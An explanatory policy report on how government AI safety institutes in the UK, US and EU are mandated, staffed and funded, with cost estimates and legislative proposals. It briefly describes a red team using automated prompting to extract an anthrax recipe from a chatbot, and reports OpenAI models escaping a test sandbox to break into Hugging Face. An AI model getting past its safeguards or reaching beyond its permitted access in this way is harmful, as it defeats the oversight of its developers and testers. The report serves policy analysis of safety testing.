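# Staffing, Funding and Mandates of Government AI Safety Institutes

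## What government AI safety institutes are and what their founders must decide

An AI safety institute is a publicly funded government body that tests advanced AI models for serious risks, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023. About ten governments now have one, though some use "security" or "standards" in the name instead of the original "safety". Researchers and engineers work there alongside career civil servants. They examine models that companies give them access to, sometimes before release. They report their findings to the company and to ministers, and make some of them public.

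Government AI safety bodies differ a good deal in what they may do. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the UK, US and Japanese institutes together as government bodies with technical staff, a remit limited to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. Their main work is evaluation, meaning structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. The paper lists research, the development of standards, and cooperation between governments, industry and society as their other work. It treats the EU AI Office separately because the Office regulates the whole European AI market as well as evaluating models. The paper dates from October 2024, and the US government has since rewritten its institute's tasks, but the distinction between bodies that only test and bodies that also regulate is still the most useful one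 to draw first.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The institute released its findings six days after the announcement.

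A test like this requires access to the model, which in both countries depends on the developer's consent. The US center makes voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The UK's AI Security Institute counts pre-deployment access, or permission to test a model before its release, among its resources.

The staff then decide what to look for. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), ministers named four areas: capabilities that help malicious actors, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and behaviour that could lead to loss of human control. Hacking is the obvious place to start for a model with the reputation of Mythos. One UK institute exercise is a 32-step attack on a corporate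 network that usually takes a skilled human about 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster.

A single test run is weak evidence of what a model can do. The think tank IFP, which estimated the cost of this work for the US center in 2026, pointed out that performance increasingly depends on scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies its tools and organises its steps. Testers therefore have to try different set-ups before they can claim to have seen the model's best performance. They also read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, because a model may succeed by brute force or fail because a question is flawed.

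Testing the safeguards is a separate job, done by a red team that acts as an attacker. The New York Times watched four of the UK institute's experts ask a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

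The developer receives the results, tries to fix the weakness and reports back. In a written answer to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Narayan (2026) described the institute's role as measuring capabilities and recommending ways to reduce the risk. Some findings also appear in the developer's own safety documents. According to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Anthropic's document on Mythos and OpenAI's on GPT-5.6 credit the UK institute with finding multiple vulnerabilities and the US center with none. Other findings are shared only with certain government agencies and companies.

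An institute's evaluation report does not certify that a model is safe. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ruled that out in 2023 because evaluations may miss the limits of a model's capabilities. It also said the institute would not be responsible for release decisions. An evaluation therefore matters only as far as a developer or a minister acts on it. The US center seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government forced the model offline in 2026, but the publication Transformer judged that the tests had little influence on the decision.

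### Why governments test in-house

Developers test their own models, and a few private organisations test them too. DSIT argued that governments should also do so because developers' tests follow no common standard, outsiders cannot verify the results, and officials cannot write sensible rules for a technology they do not understand. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the UK institute, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The department also argued that only governments can run national security tests, because these draw on very sensitive knowledge.

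That last argument is the hardest to answer, but it applies to only some of the work. The US center leads unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on the rest. IFP wants a much larger center, but it assigned few staff to tests of general capability because industry already does them well, and it thought outsiders could do much of the research on hidden backdoors. Founders can reasonably ask whether each proposed test needs secret knowledge, independence from the developer, or neither.

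Governments also need experts on staff simply so that ministers have someone to ask. IFP described how the White House hastily assembled a task force after the release of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the agency that defends critical infrastructure still lacked access to Mythos weeks later. Araujo and colleagues recorded three complaints from critics of the early institutes: that they specialise too narrowly, that they duplicate existing bodies such as those that write standards, and that they may lose their impartiality because they are close to industry. The narrow specialism is partly intentional, but founders can address the other two complaints in how they design an institute.

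### Founding and renaming

The UK institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better fitted its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The founding paper had also promised tests for bias and discrimination, but these are not among the research areas listed on the institute's 2026 website. In July 2026 the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* broke up the institute's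 parent department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government.

The US center opened in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. On 3 June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its work also changed. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* tasked the center with assessing adversaries' AI systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

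The center's third name came from President Trump's September 2026 order that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By 12 October it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Its published task list matches the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" replacing "AI".

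### The main institutes compared

The table's 2022 and 2024 sums and its US staff count come from Araujo and colleagues. The higher UK staff count comes from the AI Safety Institute's job advertisement *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, which closed on 6 April 2026. The figure for the US appropriation, the money Congress actually provides, comes from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A dash marks entries with no dated figure or firm detail.

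| Institute | Parent body | Origin and legal basis | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office (from July 2026) | Ministerial decision, November 2023; not a regulator | "around 250" (April 2026) or "roughly 100" (May 2026) | £66m a year (mid-2026) |
| US: CAISSI | NIST, Commerce Department | Executive decision, November 2023; tasks not in statute (July 2026) | Around a dozen (October 2024) | $10m appropriation (fiscal 2026) |
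| EU: AI Office | European Commission | Launched early 2024; regulator under the EU AI Act | – | €46.5m for set-up (2024) |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | Established February 2024; no regulatory powers | – | Unclear (2024) |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | – | Existing body, given the role in 2024 | – | $37m for set-up (2022) |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | – | Getting under way in 2024 | – | C$50m, a total (April 2024) |
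| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Opened November 2024 | – | – |
| India | – | In existence by May 2026 | – | – |
| France: AI Evaluation Center | – | In existence by 2024 | – | Unclear (2024) |
| Australia | – | Opened 2026 | – | – |

The two UK staff counts most likely cover different groups of people, since they are a month apart and growth cannot explain the gap. The institute's website gives "100+ technical staff" and lists policy, operations and strategy teams separately, so "roughly 100 employees" in The New York Times probably leaves those teams out, while the job advertisement covers everyone. The difference matters to anyone using the UK as a model. It also affects estimates of the US center's size. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that the UK institute had more than three times the US center's staff, which puts the US center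 below about 83 people on one count and below about 33 on the other.

Funding figures are even harder to compare. The UK institute's £66 million is for one financial year, while the £240 million in Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, from June 2025, is its share of a settlement that covers several years. A newspaper column, Mint's *AI oversight*, credits the institute with the £240 million "and an annual budget of about £66 million", but the annual budget is probably part of the larger award. The New York Times reported £360 million in May 2026, which looks like the total since the institute began. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October without saying what period it covers. The May figure cannot include this money, which was announced five months later, even though £240 million and £120 million add up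 to £360 million.

Comparisons between countries also depend on what each budget figure includes. The UK's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate in The New York Times. In fiscal 2026, the US center had a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, for a total of about $15 million. Transformer included the loan and found that the UK had almost six times as much. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, used the $10 million appropriation alone and put the US budget at about one-eighth of the UK's. Both ratios are fair, but readers need to know whether the loan is included to interpret them.

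### The decisions and their order

A *mandate* is a body's set of tasks, together with the powers and the legal or ministerial authority behind them. *Secondment* is a temporary posting in which a person works for one body while still employed by another, which usually keeps paying their salary. A *fixed-term appointment* is direct employment that ends on a set date. *Rotation* is the planned replacement of staff after a set period, and can apply to both secondees and direct employees. Officials often blur these terms. When Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the US center should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", he could have meant any of the last three, which have different costs and risks.

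A founder settles the mandate first, because the tasks determine what the institute must pay for. Next come the budget and then the staffing, which means deciding how many people to employ directly, at what pay, and how many to borrow. Those staffing choices shape how long people stay and the rules on ties with AI companies, where many of the people with the right skills already work. If the institute would still have too few staff for its tasks, the founder has to look for a host organisation or for partners to share the testing. Founders usually consider protection for the director and for the right to publish last, though it belongs in the founding document with the mandate. Governments do not always follow this order. The UK announced its £100 million in funding seven months before it published the institute's founding paper.

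At the US center, the first two decisions do not match. Since 2025 its mandate has ranged from testing American models for weapons risks to tracking foreign competitors and shaping international standards. IFP estimated that the whole list would cost $84 million a year, and that a reduced version, without many of the secondary tasks, would cost $26 million. The center had about $15 million. IFP assumes that one employee's full cost is about $350,000, then adds allowances for overheads, contracts and computing. By the same formula, $84 million would fund about 185 people and $15 million about 33. These numbers are rough, and they come from a group that is arguing for more money. IFP concedes that a flat salary overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior engineers, but even a large error would leave most of the gap.

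If Congress provides no more money and the government drops none of the tasks, the center has to find people whom someone else pays. IFP mentions two ways to do this. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, federal agencies can borrow staff from universities and other outside bodies. Under an arrangement called a detail, another agency lends an employee without charge. IFP doubts that these would be enough even for the reduced version. They also give the founder less control over later decisions, because the lending employer has a say in how long the secondee stays. When the posting ends, the center loses much of what the secondee has learned about testing.

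## Writing the mandate: tasks, powers and legal basis

The mandate is a founder's first decision. It sets which risks the institute covers, what it does about them, whether developers must give it access to their models, which department houses it, and whether its authority comes from a law or a minister's decision. The UK, the US and the EU have made these choices differently.

The UK institute's mandate comes from a paper ministers published in 2023 and Peter Kyle's 2025 decision to concentrate on security. The US center's mandate comes from a June 2025 Commerce Department statement. The White House added tasks the following month in its AI Action Plan, such as leading tests of the most advanced models for national security risks and studying Chinese models for Communist Party messaging. The plan lists these tasks as recommended policy actions, so they create no legal duty and provide no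 funding.

The EU AI Office enforces the EU AI Act. Its strongest powers concern general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and underlie products such as chatbots. The European Commission, which includes the Office, is the only enforcer of the rules on these models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use its full powers under the Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and seek access to it, including its source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

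| | UK institute | US center | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Ministers' decisions, 2023 and 2025 | Commerce Secretary's statement, June 2025; AI Action Plan, July 2025 | EU AI Act |
| Risks | Security risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyber, biological and chemical; foreign AI systems | Risks from general-purpose models, within a wider remit over the AI market |
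| Main work | Evaluation, research, information exchange | Unclassified evaluation, voluntary standards, study of foreign AI | Supervision, evaluation, enforcement |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory on request |
| Power over release | None | None | Can restrict, withdraw or recall |
| Who can change it | Ministers | The Commerce Secretary or the president | EU legislators |

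### Which risks to cover

The main argument for a short list of risks is that other agencies can handle the rest. Araujo and colleagues point out that AI will affect almost every sector and that each sector's own agency is usually best placed to respond. The most advanced models are different because they change so fast that governments need a dedicated body to keep up. The UK government reasons similarly. Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that the vast majority of AI systems need regulation at the point of use, and that the government would help existing regulators build the skills for it.

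This division works only if those regulators acquire the skills. Otherwise nobody is responsible for a risk that the institute drops. In 2023 DSIT planned tests for psychological harm, loss of privacy and damage to democracy, and it expected the list to grow. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, a May 2024 critique from a British research body, called for more evaluation of AI in the settings where people use it, carried out with sector regulators. The UK instead narrowed the institute's work. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, sees a similar problem in the US. He said in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

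The wording of the list matters as well as its length. The US Department of Commerce told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks" and left loss of human control off the list. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, the models used an unknown flaw to reach the internet while searching for solutions to the test. Staff at the US center who proposed testing for such behaviour a year earlier might have struggled to call the risk demonstrable. The UK's 2023 list already included models that deceive their operators or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

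DSIT dealt with this uncertainty by giving the institute a broad mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity", and letting it adjust its activities within that mission. Founders can copy this and attach a shorter list of current priorities, which ministers review each year. They should also require any minister who removes a risk from the list to say publicly which body will take it over, a safeguard the UK did not have.

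Sometimes a separate body is better placed to handle a related risk. In October 2026 the UK government announced a national AI Biosecurity Lab and new funding for the institute, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. The lab will use AI to detect and track biological threats, while the institute tests whether AI models could help someone create them. Both bodies need some of the same biologists, so both mandates should explain which work belongs to which body.

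### Testing, research, standards and enforcement

Testing is central to the UK and US mandates, and it needs supporting research because the methods are still immature. DSIT set a sensible limit in 2023 when it said the UK institute would focus on research that universities and companies cannot or will not do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute should also not become a research funder or lead the public sector's adoption of AI, because its technical staff are its most critical asset. They want it to take on one new job, helping British companies that test AI. The institute would help set requirements for these companies, and the national accreditation service would certify those that met them. They accept that this would require a political decision to widen the mandate.

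Standards work follows from testing, since testers know which measurements are reliable. Several other national institutes use Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software. The US center writes guidelines and voluntary standards with the rest of NIST. But it also has the task of resisting foreign regulation, and the US Department of Commerce has made it industry's main contact in government. The same small staff therefore has to ask a developer for candid access, look for faults in its model and defend its commercial interests abroad. Governments setting up an institute would do better to give the promotional work to a trade department.

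Whether the institute should also enforce rules is more contested, and British politicians and campaigners have made three different proposals. The campaign group ControlAI wants the institute to become an independent regulator. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a statutory body that could test AI systems before they go on sale and withdraw risky ones. In November the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) for legal powers that the institute lacks. Under its plan, as described in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a new regulator separate from the institute could pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and the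 institute would supply the technical evidence.

A body that both tests and enforces can act on its own findings. The US center cannot, and Transformer noted that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it. But a developer will probably share less with testers who can fine it, and testers who must defend their decisions in court will spend much of their time preparing evidence for lawyers. A single body could also lack specialist knowledge. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, raise this objection to the Joint Committee's plan, because healthcare and legal services use AI in very different ways.

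For a new institute with few staff, separation looks like the better choice, as long as someone with power has to respond to its findings. The mandate can require the minister or the regulator to answer each serious finding in writing by a fixed date. This costs almost nothing and would make it harder to quietly ignore the testers.

### Voluntary or compulsory access

The UK institute has gained a lot from voluntary access. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, according to Narayan. In October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI reported working with the UK and US testers to strengthen the safeguards on their models. Whittaker noted in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the developers had provided deep access to their systems. A voluntary arrangement can start without legislation, and a willing developer may offer more help than a law could specify.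 In May 2026 the government told Parliament that the institute was one of the few labs to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they released their models, according to Westminster Brief.

Four months later, on 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched a major model, Mythos 5.1, for selected American organisations and did not give it to the British institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* described this as the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, in a letter that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

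On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior US official said the government wanted time to secure American systems first, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story ran in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The policy the US official described does not necessarily conflict with the British test of GPT-6 Astra, because the Americans could have reviewed that model first. But a delay can do as much harm as a refusal if the model goes on sale before the British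 tests finish.

On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico report and a Telegraph report of 11 October that the White House had changed course. But access may not have fully returned. Narayan did not list every model, and the one he named came from Google, which was not one of the two companies in the reported White House request. Mythos 5.1 had also been unavailable to the institute since 1 September. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to The Indian Express, but Narayan said that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

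The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. It asked for a statutory right of access. The government has been slower to commit. In July, two months before the dispute, Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually be part of its approach, and pointed to the access the institute already had.

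A British law would have solved only part of the problem, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the US or China, outside UK jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to organisations there. Earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A company under such an order could not obey a British demand for access without breaking American law. The EU's compulsory powers face the same limit when a developer keeps a model off the European market. Compulsory powers help an institute when a company is reluctant, but overcoming a foreign government's veto requires an agreement between governments.

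Founders who have to rely on developers' goodwill can still put their expectations in a written agreement. It should specify which version of the model the institute receives, whether the safeguards are on or off, how long testing lasts and when the developer must report an incident. It should also be public. Transformer reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed details of the US center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation. The agreement should also name everyone who gets access, because permission for a state institute does not extend to other groups unless the text includes them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes access for governments from access for independent evaluators and for the security researchers who fix vulnerabilities.

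### The host department

The US center has good reasons to stay in NIST, where it can draw on the agency's measurement work and its Information Technology Laboratory. But NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth, and that goal can conflict with warning that a profitable model is dangerous. Transformer reported that some members of Congress have discussed moving the center to another department. The Department of Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The State Department has expertise in international diplomacy, and the Department of War (formerly Defense) has expertise in military uses. A smaller change would be to make the center a separate agency within Commerce.

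Part of the argument for moving the center out of NIST is that NIST is far from the people who hold power. Commerce formally made the decision to block Anthropic's models in 2026, but Transformer described it as the result of a struggle among people close to the president. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. According to CNA, a White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring the center's leadership closer to AI decisions. Supporters think the change could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute its findings to suit the industry.

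British experience suggests that the choice of department matters less than these arguments imply. In July 2026 Transformer judged the UK institute more influential across government than the US center. The UK institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. It built these links while it was part of the science department, before it moved to the Cabinet Office that month. A founder can therefore choose a host for practical reasons, such as its hiring powers, secure facilities and distance from trade promotion, and use the mandate to give the institute direct access to decision-makers.

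### Statute or ministerial decision

A mandate set by a minister can be changed quickly. At the end of November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave the UK institute new international work without asking Parliament for a law. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that the institute would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Ministers also narrowed its work to security in 2025 without a law, and a future government could close it the same way. ControlAI claims that the government has already promised to give the institute a statutory basis.

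In the US, people with different fears about the center's future want Congress to protect it by law. Mahmood (2026) wants Congress to authorise the center so that it can carry out the administration's priorities and so that a later administration cannot redirect it. His paper, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, was written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. Transformer, which is critical of the current administration's treatment of the center, also argues that a law would make it harder for a hostile government to abolish it.

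Three US proposals would provide that law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, from the Republican representative Jay Obernolte, has advanced furthest. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In July it was still waiting for further action. The bill would write the center into statute, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise funding through fiscal 2032. It also calls for a study of whether the center should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers. The center would otherwise continue its present work with more stability.

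The Great American AI Act would change much more. Obernolte wrote this discussion draft with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Kelley (2026) reported on it in early June in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The draft would move the center out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, and would put it in charge of licensing the private organisations that audit AI models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Most Democrats would not accept the draft's limits on state laws. By July, its sponsors had not introduced it and were trying to pass parts of it separately.

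The Future of AI Innovation Act, which Senator Todd Young introduced on 26 February 2026, would keep the center in NIST. According to the unofficial tracker Congress.wiki, it would also create a consortium of outside organisations and a testing programme that ends after seven years. Testing and standards would remain voluntary. The act would protect some of the confidential data developers provide and extend NIST's authority to hire technical experts until 2035. By May the bill had not advanced beyond introduction.

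All three proposals will lapse unless they pass before the new Congress opens in January 2027. Democrats won both houses in November, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for laws on the safety of frontier models, but considers the scope and timing uncertain with a Republican president. The firm also describes two bills that would do more than protect the center. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would create a NIST-led process for testing and verifying models.

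The drawback of a statute is that its wording can become outdated. The EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but its definition focuses on AI systems in use and on outcomes such as physical damage. The Institute for Law & AI showed how a security incident involving a model could fall outside that definition. The Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches. In the US, Obernolte proposed removing his own bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number.

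Some people in the UK government would rather build technical skills before writing detailed rules. A government witness told a parliamentary committee that static regulation may not suit where the technology is going. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a compromise that would give ministers interim powers and leave the design of a new regulator to a later bill.

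Founders can avoid most of this conflict by dividing the mandate between a statute and a shorter document that ministers can revise each year. The statute should contain what a future minister might be tempted to remove: the institute's existence, basic mission and right of access, and the duty to answer its findings. The shorter document should contain the list of tests, the priority risks and the staffing numbers. If no law is likely soon, a published ministerial decision can use the same division, although the next minister could cancel all of it.

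### Turning a vague clause into a usable one

Nobody could tell whether an institute had fulfilled a mandate to "assess frontier risks", or how many people it would take. The drafter should start by identifying who will use the results to make a decision. For cyber risks in the UK, that could be the responsible minister and the National Cyber Security Centre, which may have to warn hospitals or power companies.

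Those users need a specific product. A short report would help a minister more than a table of test scores. It could explain how far the model got in an attack on a realistic network, how it compared with earlier models and with a skilled person, and whether its safeguards held. It should also explain what the tests could not establish. The AI Security Institute's (2026) letter to Burnham on 29 November about growing AI risks is a simple example of a product with a named user.

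The deadline depends on when the user has to act. The UK institute's findings came six days after the first Mythos model was announced, though the institute may have had the model for longer. Ten working days from the start of access is a demanding target for an experienced team, and a new institute may need more time in its first year.

The drafter then has to ask what power the institute needs to deliver the report on time. Without a statutory right, it needs a signed agreement and a way to make a refusal visible. To produce the report, it needs people who can build and attack a test network, engineers who can get the best performance from a model, and staff with the clearance to discuss results with the security services. It also needs enough capacity to handle several models at once, because developers may release them at the same time. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched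 three models between them, according to ITPro.

The finished clause might read:

> Within ten working days of receiving a new frontier model, the institute will report to the minister and the National Cyber Security Centre on how far the model can attack a corporate network, how well its safeguards prevent this, and what the tests could not establish. The institute will seek access before release, with safeguards on and off, under a published agreement with the developer. If a developer refuses or delays access, the director will inform the minister and the responsible parliamentary committee within five working days. The minister will reply to each report in writing within ten working days. The institute will keep enough network security specialists, model engineers and security-cleared staff to test three models at once.

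The new clause is longer and covers only one risk, so a full mandate would need a similar one for each priority. Writing them out shows a minister how much work the original three words implied. It also lets the finance ministry estimate the cost, because the clause's last sentence roughly determines how many specialists the institute must employ.

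## Matching the budget to the mandate

To cost a mandate, the founder multiplies the number of people its tasks need by the full cost of employing one person for a year, then adds the cost of support staff, contracts and computing. Budget officials count staff in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full-time work for a year. The number of people each task needs is hard to estimate because no country has run an institute long enough to be sure of it.

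The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has published the most detailed public estimate of what the US center's work would cost. The center had about $15 million in 2026. IFP estimated that it would need $26 million a year for a limited version and $84 million to carry out every AI Action Plan task that concerns readiness for advanced AI.

### From tasks to a total

The think tank's researchers spoke to people at leading evaluation organisations and compared their estimates with staffing at bodies such as the UK institute. They sorted the center's tasks into four workstreams and estimated the staff cost of each. The last column below shows each cost divided by $350,000, their approximate figure for one employee.

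| Workstream | Cost per year | Approximate FTE |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5m | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6m | 70 |
| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | $13.7m | 39 |
| Distribute findings, shape international standards, work with industry | $10.2m | 29 |
| Total | $52.0m | 149 (after rounding) |

The $350,000 figure is based on a salary of $195,200, the top step of the federal GS-15 grade in Washington in 2025. The researchers multiplied that salary by 1.8, roughly the ratio of NIST's internal operating costs to its salaries.

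The $52 million appears to cover only technical and policy staff. The Institute for Progress then adds one support post for every six to ten technical staff, and 10% for other overheads. It budgets 10% of the resulting subtotal for contracts and grants, and 8% for computing. The table below applies these rules with one support post per six technical staff and with one per ten.

| Item | One support post per 10 technical staff | One support post per 6 technical staff |
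|---|---|---|
| Technical and policy staff | $52.0m | $52.0m |
| Support staff | $5.2m | $8.7m |
| Other overheads | $5.7m | $6.1m |
| Contracts and grants | $6.3m | $6.7m |
| Computing | $5.0m | $5.3m |
| Total (after rounding) | $74.2m | $78.7m |

The published assumptions therefore leave between $5 million and $10 million of the $84 million unexplained. One support post for every four technical staff would account for the difference, but the think tank describes a lower ratio of support staff. Its researchers put their full workings in a public spreadsheet, which anyone using the $84 million in a budget bid should check for the missing items. The costing gives the figure as "up to $84M", while Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends at least $84 million.

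The cost of one more post is more useful to a founder than the total. On these assumptions, it is about $454,000 a year, including overheads, contracts and computing. The sample clause on cyberattacks requires enough staff to test three models at once. If each model needs six testers, and four more people maintain the practice networks, the institute needs 22 specialists and two to four support staff, at a total cost of $11 million to $12 million a year. This one duty could cost more than the US center's entire annual appropriation, although the team sizes are guesses that an experienced tester should correct.

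### Which assumptions to distrust

The think tank's use of one salary for everyone has little effect on the total. Paying 50 senior engineers $50,000 more each would add $2.5 million before benefits, or about 3%.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* provides a better check. It requests $16.05 million to add 34 posts to the center. Most of the scientists and engineers would earn either $143,913 or $169,279, well below the think tank's $195,200. Pay and benefits account for only $5.1 million of the increase. Research contracts and outside services cost about the same, and most of the rest is for equipment, utilities, grants and similar costs.

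The officials also assumed that the new posts would produce only 25 FTE in the first year, because filling them takes time. Budget staff call this reduction a lapse, and the think tank's published method does not mention one. A new institute that budgets as if every post were filled from the first day will have money left over at the end of the year, which a finance ministry may take as a sign that it asked for too much.

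If all 34 posts were filled for the whole year and other spending stayed the same, the NIST plan would cost about $520,000 per post. At that rate, the think tank's 164 to 173 posts, including support, would cost about $86 million to $90 million. Two quite different ways of spending the money therefore give similar totals. The figure of 149 technical and policy staff is the most debatable, because all of NIST's AI work, including the center, had funding for 82 FTE in fiscal 2026.

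The computing budget is harder to check. At 8%, the center would have about $5 million a year for computing. That might be enough if developers run the models on their own machines and the institute connects remotely, but it would cover little of the cost if the institute had to keep a developer's model on its own secure hardware. The US center may have to do this, because its agreements with developers allow tests in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

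The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* gives a second estimate, for a proposed enlarged center with its own high-security computing facilities. The center would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run and $155 million to $275 million to set up. The first estimate, from the think tank, has no separate set-up cost. Tripling its computing share to 24% would add only about $10 million a year, so buildings and secure hardware are the bigger risk to the budget. A founder should decide early whether the institute needs to hold the most sensitive models itself.

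The Institute for Progress also assumes, probably too optimistically, that a test can run for many years before it needs a major update, which would let engineers move from building tests to running them. Models completed the UK institute's 32-step network attack in the spring of 2026, and a test that models can finish is less useful for assessing the next, stronger model. Testing methods also become outdated. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor pointed out in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* that older tests check only an AI agent's final answer, such as whether it booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake along the way. A founder should therefore treat most of the 70 FTE for building tests and standards as a permanent cost.

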